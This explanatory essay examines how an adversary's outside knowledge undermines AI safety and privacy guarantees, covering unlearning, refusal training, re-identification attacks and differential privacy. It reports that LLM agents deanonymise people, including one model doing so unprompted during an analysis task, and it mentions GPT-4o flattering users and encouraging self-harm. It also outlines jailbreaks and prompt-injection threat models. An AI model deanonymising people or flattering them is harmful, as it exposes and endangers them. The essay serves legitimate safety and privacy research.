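# Side information and the limits of AI safety guarantees

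## What is side information, and where do safety guarantees overlook it?

Side information is anything useful that an adversary has from a source other than the system or release being protected. It can be a fact, a document, a dataset, a piece of software or a second AI model. The adversary is anyone who wants to learn or do what the protection is meant to prevent. The idea comes from research on data privacy. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, by Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), lists "auxiliary information", "external knowledge" and "background knowledge" as other names for it, and the web, public records and knowledge of the field as sources. They warn that deleting names and addresses from a file does not make it anonymous, because someone who also has the voter roll may still be able to identify a person from their postcode, sex and date of birth.

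AI developers now make similar claims, such as that a model has forgotten someone's data or that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. Whether such a claim is true often depends on what the person using the model already knows, but developers usually don't mention this when they make the claim.

### A four-digit code

Suppose a shop prints the last two digits of a customer's four-digit code on a receipt. A stranger who finds the receipt can narrow the code from 10,000 possibilities to 100, but someone who had already watched the customer type the first two digits now knows the whole code.

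The standard description of this difference uses a prior and a posterior, which are the probabilities the adversary assigns before and after seeing the output. The stranger's prior for the correct code is 1 in 10,000 and the posterior is 1 in 100. The onlooker goes from 1 in 100 to certainty. The receipt multiplied both probabilities by 100, but only the onlooker can now use the code.

Most outputs are less clear-cut than printed digits and only make some possibilities likelier than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

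posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the output is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the receipt shows only a smudged hint, nine times as likely to appear if the code is 3847 as if it is anything else. The stranger starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 for that code and ends at 9 to 9,999, still less than one chance in a thousand. An onlooker who had already narrowed the code down to 3847 and one other, equally likely, starts at 1 to 1 and ends at 9 to 1, or 90%. The receipt gives only the ratio of nine, so nobody could predict either result without also knowing the starting odds.

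Ganta and colleagues generalize this. They represent the adversary's outside knowledge as a prior distribution over all possible databases, and the adversary's conclusions as the posterior obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the published output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to language models. It compares how confident an adversary is in the right answer to a harmful question before and after questioning the model.

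### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about the receipt must specify what the shop releases (the last two digits), what it protects (the whole code) and against whom. The full version might be "the last two digits leave 100 equally likely codes for anyone who knows nothing about the first two", which is correct. The shorter version, "the last two digits leave 100 possible codes", sounds like a fact about the receipt alone, but it is false for the onlooker, and the customer couldn't tell that from the wording. Readers are likely to assume it holds against anyone.

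Security researchers write down the third part as a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, can do and knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data and design, while black-box attackers may be able to send it queries but know little or nothing else. Grey-box attackers fall in between. These categories cover only knowledge about the system. A professional virologist and a curious teenager with the same chatbot account are therefore both black-box attackers, although they would get very different things out of the same answer. The taxonomy's chapter on generative AI has headings for the attacker's goals and capabilities but none for knowledge.

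Definitions in the style of cryptography have a similar emphasis. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) collects the adversary's capabilities in a set, with flags for whether the adversary can see the model and whether it can choose the context in which the model answers. These capabilities describe the adversary's access but don't specify what it knows about the subject.

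Some papers state more fully what the adversary knows. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), which studies secrets that an assistant holds alongside a user's request, devotes a paragraph to it. The adversary knows which model is in use and what sort of material surrounds the secret, but not the secret itself, and it does not need the exact instructions the assistant received. The paper also singles out two assumptions on which its analysis depends: the adversary must know how long the secret is, and the instructions must name the value to protect. Anyone running a real assistant can check whether these conditions match their own system.

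Glukhov and colleagues include the third part in their mathematical definition. Their guarantee caps the expected leak at ε over k questions for every adversary whose prior belongs to a stated collection. The definition makes it explicit that the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who knows more than anyone in that collection. The most ambitious version of the third part would cover anyone, whatever they know. Differential privacy tries to provide this by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

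### Five safeguards and the claims made for them

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data, called the forget set. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, connect early interest in it to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the forget set the "gold standard", and exact unlearning is any method with an equivalent result. The usual claim is that a person's data no longer influences the model, so the model's users cannot obtain that data from it.

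In capability removal, a developer alters a trained model to remove a skill or field of knowledge, rather than particular records, so that the model can no longer perform a dangerous task. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) states the common claim that even if a user jailbreaks the model, using a prompt designed to get past its safety training, the model no longer has the hazardous knowledge.

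Data filtering acts earlier, when the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They reasoned that attackers would find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that had never learned the material.

Output redaction withholds the sensitive parts of a text or a model's answer and releases the rest, with the claim that the rest is safe to read. It can be done by a clerk with a black pen or automatically by a chatbot's output filter. Bogen and colleagues doubt that filters can make outputs safe, because controlling harm would mean anticipating what people might do with an output in a potentially infinite number of contexts.

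Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and Li and colleagues call it the primary safeguard against malicious use. Its defenders usually claim that a malicious user gets nothing useful from a model that reliably refuses.

Developers usually state the first two parts of a guarantee when they make these claims and omit the third. The last column of the table lists an assumption that each claim needs.

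| Safeguard | Released | Protected | The adversary must lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | The updated model | The deleted data | The earlier model, or a record of its answers |
| Capability removal | The altered model | The dangerous capability | Related material with which to retrain it |
| Data filtering | A model trained on the filtered data | The knowledge left out | The missing text, or a source for it |
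| Output redaction | The remaining text | The withheld parts | Enough context to work out the gaps |
| Refusal training | The answers the model does give | The answer it declines to give | A way to build that answer from the others |

### The kinds of side information

The simplest kind of side information is facts about the target, such as the first two digits of a code or a patient's age and postcode. These facts help the adversary interpret what the system has released.

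When the release is an AI model, related documents have a second use, because the user can give them to the model. The same textbook chapter, for example, could be used as in-context information or for fine-tuning. In-context information is text that the user or a search tool supplies along with the question. The model can draw on it while answering, but the text does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects last beyond the conversation.

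How much of this a user can do depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer provides access through an interface, it keeps the weights, and users exchange text with the model over the internet. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service, on their own terms. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can then switch off any filter outside the model and modify the model itself as they please, unmonitored. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats harm under malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. For such a model, "what is released" has to include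 whatever people can turn it into with the data they hold.

Open release also makes an earlier version of the model available as side information. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous one. OpenAI cannot withdraw its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way. Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads of it a month, and people can compare their copies with any later release. Offering a model only through an interface gives better protection, though users may have saved old answers. Sometimes developers may keep two versions available on purpose. For fields where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted original to approved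 users.

The adversary may also have another model. In Glukhov and colleagues' set-up, the adversary is itself a language model that makes its own guesses about the answer and queries the protected model only for what it is missing. Such models are easy to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

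Security researchers are more used to writing down an attacker's knowledge of the safeguard than other kinds of side information. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) concerns attackers who plant text in emails and files for an AI agent to read. It distinguishes a static adversary, who knows the agent's tools but not its defence, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and designs the text to evade it. It requires any claim of robustness to hold against the adaptive adversary. Vassilev and colleagues likewise count knowledge of the defences as part of a white-box attack.

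The last kind of side information is the answers to other queries, from the same conversation or a separate one. Glukhov and colleagues call the adversary's store of these answers a "knowledge pile". Each answer changes the adversary's prior for the next, so a reply from which a newcomer would learn very little can be enough for someone who has already asked nine questions to work out the protected information. Combining individually acceptable answers to learn something protected is called composition.

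### WMDP and what its score measures

Much of the research on capability removal and data filtering relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions. Later papers use 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, divides into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

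The word "proxy" means that the questions stand in for truly dangerous ones, which would help attackers if made public. They cover knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it, and the test's developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The score is therefore indirect evidence, whether high or low. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a plan.

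Both readings are about the model on its own, and the score doesn't account for information the user already has. This applies even to material in the test itself. Li and colleagues describe part of the biology material as mostly knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. If a user has already looked it up, the model's lack of that knowledge is not much of an obstacle.

Glukhov and colleagues use WMDP questions differently. They measure how confident the adversary's own model is in the correct option before and after it queries the protected model. The result depends on which adversary they chose, as it should, because it measures what the protected model adds.

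## How did outside knowledge break anonymised data?

Deleting names and addresses from a file protects the people in it only if nobody can identify them using information from elsewhere. Since the 1990s, researchers have shown several times that people in such files can be identified, each time using a kind of information that the publisher had not considered.

### The governor's hospital records

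In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical records on about 135,000 employees and family members. Believing the data were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, doubted that the data were anonymous and bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars.

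*k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that the voter list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex, and that the medical file also contained the last three. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. A hospital record with the same three details therefore appeared to be his, along with its diagnoses and prescriptions.

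This was a linkage attack, which means identifying a person in an anonymised dataset by matching its records with outside information. The voter list contained no medical information and the medical file contained no names, so each looked harmless on its own. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans, so Weld was not unusual in having a rare combination of details.

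### k-anonymity

Sweeney's remedy was to make every match ambiguous. The publisher first lists the attributes that outsiders could look up elsewhere, such as birth date, sex and ZIP code. Researchers call this set a quasi-identifier because the attributes can identify someone together even if none does so alone. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values occurs in at least k records. To achieve this, the publisher makes the values coarser, for example by giving only the year of birth or leaving off the last digit of the ZIP code. If k is 5, someone who knows all the listed details about a patient will still find at least five records that fit.

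A patient's diagnosis can be revealed even when several records match her details. In one of Sweeney's example tables, where k is 2, both black women born in 1965 have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a particular woman is one of them learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. Two later variants of k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, add requirements about the mix of diagnoses within each group.

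A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to draw up the list of attributes. Sweeney formally assumes that the data holder can tell which attributes in the private data may also appear in external information. She immediately adds that "the data holder cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows", and that a mistake will leave people easier to identify than the holder intended. She suggests that contracts and policies can help, but for the rest of the paper she assumes the list is correct. So k-anonymity has a defined adversary, someone who knows the listed attributes and nothing else useful, but the publisher has to judge whether any real adversary fits that description.

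Sweeney also showed that a publisher could undo its own anonymisation by releasing two anonymised versions of the same data. In her example, one table gives a white man's exact year of birth but only four digits of his ZIP code, while the other gives his full ZIP code but only his decade of birth. Each table is 2-anonymous. But both list his medical problem, so a reader can match the tables on that column and recover his exact year of birth and full ZIP code together, a combination nobody else in the data has. The publisher can prevent this by deriving the second table from the first, but only if it knows about the first.

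### Two hospitals and one patient

Organisations usually don't know what data others have released. Ganta and colleagues illustrate the problem this creates with two invented hospitals in one city, each of which publishes its own k-anonymous table of discharged patients. The employer of one patient, Alice, knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
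|---|---|---|
| Group that fits Alice | ZIP code starting 130, under 30 | ZIP code starting 130, under 35 |
| Records in the group | 4 | 6 |
| Diagnoses | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2), cancer (2) |

If the employer considers every matching record equally likely to be Alice's, the probability that she has AIDS is one in four based on the first table alone and one in six based on the second alone. But AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both sets of matching records, so if she went to both hospitals about the same illness, the employer can conclude that she has AIDS.

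Both hospitals' releases satisfied k-anonymity. The attack works because each hospital published exact diagnoses and anyone who knows Alice's age and ZIP code can tell which group she is in. Ganta and colleagues found these two features throughout the methods based on k-anonymity.

They then measured the damage on two sets of census records, using occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately and compared the groups. With k at 5, the comparison revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the occupation down to four possibilities or fewer for over 60% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 95% in the second.

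Larger groups reduced the leak but made the data less informative. In the second dataset, groups averaged about 45 people with k at 10, and adding a t-closeness requirement raised the average to nearly 1,300. Even the stricter variants leaked a considerable amount. The methods were not designed for independent releases, and Ganta and colleagues don't call the leak a flaw in them. They recommend differential privacy instead, because its limit on leakage does not depend on what anyone else publishes.

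### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without demographic details. It offered a million-dollar prize for using the ratings to improve its recommendations. Netflix assured customers that they probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, even if they knew all their ratings and dates, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

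In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that a stranger could often identify a subscriber with far less outside knowledge. Their attack relies on the sparsity of the data. Each subscriber has rated only a small fraction of the thousands of films, usually including some that few others have seen, so two people's records rarely look alike. For most subscribers, no other record in the file scored above 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, even when the comparison ignored ratings and dates.

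To apply k-anonymity, Netflix would have had to specify in advance which of a subscriber's films an outsider might know about, but any film might come up in conversation with a colleague. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore stopped dividing attributes into identifying and sensitive ones. They modelled background knowledge as an arbitrary sample of the target's attributes, some of them imprecise or wrong. In this model, whatever the adversary knows about a subscriber serves as the identifier.

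A short calculation shows why a small sample can be enough. Suppose that any wrong record has at most a one in ten chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen fact about the target. If the adversary knows m such facts and the file has N records, the expected number of wrong records that agree with all of them is at most

N × 0.1^m

For the Netflix file, eight facts bring this below one in a hundred. If the file were ten times larger, the adversary would need only one more fact. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove more generally that the number of facts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

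Real adversaries misremember things, and a rule that demanded agreement on every fact would then discard the right record. For the actual file Narayanan and Shmatikov used a more forgiving score:

score of a record = sum over the known films of (weight × closeness)

Closeness measures how well the rating and date in the record agree with what the adversary believes. The weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 raters counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. If the adversary is wrong about one film, the right record gets a lower score but isn't eliminated.

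The algorithm reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This threshold is needed to avoid false matches because about seven in eight Netflix subscribers were not in the file. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the algorithm by deleting the target's record and running the attack again, and it usually correctly reported no match.

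| What the adversary knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, two possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

Dates matter most when the adversary knows few films, and without them two films were no longer enough to identify a subscriber. The condition in the last row is less demanding than it sounds, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500. The attack also narrowed the search for the 32% of subscribers whom two dated ratings did not identify, leaving about as much uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely records.

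These percentages come from simulations in which the researchers took the adversary's knowledge from the target's own record. They also tried real outside information, using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), but the site's terms limited them to a few dozen users. Two of these users matched Netflix records, with the best match 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. For nearly all the others, the lead was no more than 2. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the two identities and call the test a proof of concept. One of the matched records suggested political and religious views that the person's public ratings did not reveal.

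### Matching people by what they write

The Netflix method needs a table of films, ratings and dates, but most of what people leave online is ordinary writing. Until recently, a person had to read that writing to find clues to who wrote it. In 2006, AOL published search histories from more than half a million users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters from *The New York Times* traced one woman through her searches.

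In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access 40 of the AOL search histories, none from people who had searched for their own names. The agent produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. The researchers had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to AOL users in general.

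Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers, replacing the scoring rule with plain-language instructions to a language model. With eight known ratings, GPT-5 identified 99.0% of subscribers and the original method 98.3%. With two, GPT-5 identified 79.2%, the original method 56.0% and Claude 4.5 53.3%. The original method already worked well on tabular data when the attacker knew enough, and the main change is that an attacker no longer has to design an algorithm. In another of their tests, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases during an ordinary analysis task, without being asked to identify anyone.

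In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) worked directly from people's posts. First, a language model condenses each account into a profile of details such as the person's work, interests and location. Software then converts the profiles into lists of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates. A language model compares the candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards the doubtful ones.

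How many guesses to discard depends on how the attacker wants to balance precision and recall. Precision is the share of the remaining guesses that are right. Recall is the share of people with a match in the pool whom the attacker correctly identifies. Lermen and colleagues compared the recall of their attack with that of adaptations of the Netflix method at a fixed precision.

| Task | People sought | Candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method, 99% precision |
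|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later posts, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The Netflix method did badly partly because it had so little data. To match LinkedIn and Hacker News profiles, it used only a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. To match earlier and later posts, it used only the names of the communities where each person had written. The new attack had its smallest lead in the film test, where both methods had the same titles, ratings and dates, which a language model had extracted from the posts. Most users had mentioned very few of the same films in both places. For those who had mentioned ten or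 more of the same films, recall at 90% precision was 48.1%.

Lermen and colleagues could only use people whose identities they could check, which probably made the tests easier. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and names. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous might have written more carefully.

In the tests above, everyone sought was also in the candidate pool, but a real attacker often can't be sure of that. Suppose an attack correctly identifies half of the people who are in the pool, never confuses them with one another, and wrongly names someone for 1% of the people who are not in it. Every guess is right if everyone sought is in the pool, but about two in three are wrong if only one person in a hundred is. As with the four-digit code, the result depends on the starting odds. When Lermen and colleagues varied those odds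 for the earlier and later Reddit posts, they estimated that one version of their attack would still have a recall of about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

For one of the datasets, the researchers did not already have the names of the people in it. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI interviewer had conducted them, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists' transcripts that mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. The model found the right publications for six transcripts, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author,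 whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' transcripts, and it named 11 people. They checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but had no list of participants to confirm this.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to be anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". If so, the attack did not break any guarantee Anthropic had made. Participants may have understood it differently, since in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer assured people that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you".

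### How common are successful attacks?

Some specialists in health data think these demonstrations have led people to overestimate the risk. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) re-examines the Massachusetts case. The voter list had 54,805 names, but Cambridge had about 99,000 residents, so the hospital record might have belonged to an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code as Weld. Barth-Jones estimates the chance that such a man existed at about 35%.

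This figure looks too high because the calculation counts all of the 150 to 175 fifty-year-old men in the ZIP code, even though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones estimates elsewhere in the paper that about 35% of voting-age residents were unregistered. If that also held for this group, the chance would be closer to 15%, which is still more doubt than most retellings include.

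According to Barth-Jones, news coverage made the identification certain. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital treated him, what tests he had, when he left and that the diagnosis was influenza. Anyone could check the record against these facts without a voter list. This correction is convincing, but it only replaces one source of outside knowledge with another. It also makes Sweeney's assumption harder to defend, because a publisher would be less likely to think of news reports than of a public register.

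Barth-Jones is more concerned with ordinary patients, whose illnesses don't appear in the news, and with the rules introduced since. Under the Safe Harbor standard of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a publisher can give only the year of birth and at most the first three digits of the ZIP code. By Barth-Jones's count, about 7,300 other men would then have had the same details as Weld. This protects against an adversary with a voter list, but the standard still allows publishers to release diagnoses and procedures, which a relative or colleague may already know about.

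In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) found 14 attacks in which somebody had actually identified people. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records, but many of the studies were small, and they differed so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 48%. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks.

Only two of the attacks were on data that met an existing de-identification standard, and only one of those involved health records. That attack identified 2 of about 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to judge how well de-identification works. Unpublished attacks could shift the average in either direction, because journals are less likely to publish unsuccessful attacks and people with bad intentions have reason to hide successful ones.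 The reviewers have a stake in the question because they all advise governments or companies on de-identification, and *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) adds that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics.

The critics' best evidence is the 0.013% figure, but it too depends on what the intruder knew. The simulated intruder in that test had an expensive commercial database. Barth-Jones reports that under the most cautious assumptions about an intruder's knowledge, the risk could approach 0.22%, which is about 17 times as high, though still small.

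Other objections have weakened. In 2012 Barth-Jones described re-identification as expensive, slow and mathematically demanding. This is no longer true for text, since an attempt cost Li less than 50 cents and cost Lermen and colleagues between $1 and $4. El Emam and colleagues correctly object that the Netflix file would have failed the Safe Harbor standard because it included dates, but Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack could identify 84% of subscribers without any dates.

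Ko, Li, Lermen and their colleagues attacked ratings, search histories, forum posts and interviews. They did not test medical tables that met the Safe Harbor standard, so their results are no reason to reject the critics' point about the low rate for such tables.

A publisher can also try to control the side information. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that the academic literature describes no further methods of re-identification when only approved researchers have access and they cannot link the records to other data. This arrangement resembles Sweeney's suggestion about contracts, with technical controls to enforce it. A hospital can set up such a system for its own database, but not for a file that people have already downloaded.

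## Can any guarantee hold whatever the adversary already knows?

k-anonymity fails when an adversary knows something the publisher did not list. To avoid this, a guarantee would have to hold for every adversary. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Microsoft, published a proof that the most natural guarantee of this kind is impossible for any useful database. The same paper proposed a weaker one that publishers can achieve.

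### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined a disclosure as any case in which published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without the statistics. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) states the corresponding goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. Dalenius's definition allowed for outside information and covered people who were not in the data. He did not expect anyone to meet the goal fully, and *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) quotes his view that eliminating disclosures was "not operationally feasible".

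Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, explain the problem with an example about Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose exact heights are private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height. This is true even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not help.

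Few adversaries will have a fact as convenient as this one. Dwork and Naor prove, however, that such a fact exists for any database that tells people something they could not have guessed. Suppose the database answers four yes-or-no questions, and the answers, written as ones and zeros, are 1011. A secret about someone in the data is 0110. A person who knows both strings can compare them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

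1011 (published answers) compared with 0110 (secret) = 1101 (side information)

If the four answers are unpredictable, an adversary who has only 1101 learns nothing about the secret, because every four-digit secret is still equally likely. But once the adversary reads the published answers, they can repeat the comparison and recover 0110. Cryptographers call a random string used this way a one-time pad, and here the useful statistics serve as the pad.

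Real answers are partly predictable, so the full proof first condenses them into a shorter string that is almost perfectly random. If the publisher adds noise, the adversary sees slightly different answers from those used to prepare the side information. The proof therefore uses a method that produces the same short string from any two sufficiently similar sets of answers. As a result, noise does not prevent the attack if the answers are still roughly right.

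The proof assumes that the database is useful, meaning that its answers are hard to guess in advance and that a reader learns most of them. Without this assumption, a publisher could avoid revealing secrets by releasing nothing, or only random numbers. The proof also assumes that the data contain a secret, that the answers are unpredictable enough to hide it, and that the release protects it from people with no side information, since otherwise there would be no protection to break. Under these assumptions, an adversary with both the release and the side information almost always succeeds, and one with only the side information almost always fails.

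Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", because whoever prepares the side information must have seen the data. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such leaks occur, but it rules out a guarantee that they never will. Encryption can achieve a similar goal because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas the legitimate reader of a published database may also be the adversary.

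### Differential privacy

Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry replaced the absolute promise with a comparison. A randomised method K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). The inequality also holds with the datasets swapped, so one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5. When ε is 0, the output cannot depend on anyone's data, so it is useless.

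Randomised response, a survey method that the statistician S. L. Warner introduced in 1965, shows how this can work. In one version, each person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says it one time in four. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves much, but the researcher can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes. If 40% of a large group say "yes", the true figure is about 30%.

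A hospital that already holds the true answers can add noise to its results instead. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most one, so the standard method adds a random number whose average size is 1/ε, which is one patient if ε is 1 and ten if ε is 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of six useless.

The definition needs to limit the ratio between probabilities because a limit on their difference can still allow a person's full record to be published. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, consider a method that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one person's data alters the probability of any output by at most 1/n, which is tiny for a large database, but the method always exposes somebody. It fails the ratio test because a record that was impossible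 to publish before the change becomes possible after it.

Many real systems use a relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that this version still gives a meaningful guarantee if δ is smaller than about ε²/n. With a larger δ, a publisher could use a method close to the one that exposes one person at random.

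Dalenius wanted the adversary to learn nothing about a person. Differential privacy ensures only that the adversary learns little more because that person took part. The adversary may still learn Gross's height, but if that disclosure happens, "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it", as Dwork and Naor put it.

### What an adversary with side information can conclude

Kasiviswanathan and Smith express this promise in terms of an adversary's beliefs. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer that had not known this raises premiums for smokers, including Alice. The insurer's beliefs about Alice have changed a great deal, but they would have changed just as much if she had stayed out of the study. If we judged privacy by comparing the insurer's beliefs before and after the study, any informative medical research would therefore count as a breach.

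Kasiviswanathan and Smith instead compare two posteriors. As in their paper with Ganta, the adversary has a prior b over all possible databases and updates it by Bayes' rule, here after seeing an output t from method A:

belief in database x = Pr[A(x) = t] × b(x) ÷ (sum over all databases z of Pr[A(z) = t] × b(z))

They then repeat the calculation as if the publisher had replaced Alice's record with a blank before running A. By the definition of differential privacy, the replacement changes each probability of the output t by a factor of at most e^ε. The top and bottom of the fraction can each change by that much, so the adversary's belief in any database changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is about 1.22 when ε is 0.1.

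The prior b is the same in both calculations and the argument holds for any value of b, so the limit applies whether the adversary has a voter list, a relative's medical history or anything else. Conversely, Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that any method that keeps the two posteriors close enough for every possible prior must satisfy differential privacy, though perhaps with a larger ε. A publisher who wants this protection against arbitrary side information therefore cannot get it from a fundamentally weaker definition.

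### An adversary who knows every other record

To turn ε into a risk for one person, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, consider an adversary who knows everything except whether a particular person is in the database. This adversary has the complete records of everyone else and knows the target's own details. The assumption is extreme, but it simplifies the problem, because the output can no longer teach the adversary anything about the other people. If p is the prior probability that the target is in the database, the posterior is at most

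p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

The adversary's odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the database lists a clinic's patients and the adversary thinks there is a 1% chance that the target is one of them. The prior odds are 1 to 99. When ε is 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. When ε is 5, they rise to at most 148 to 99, or about 60%.

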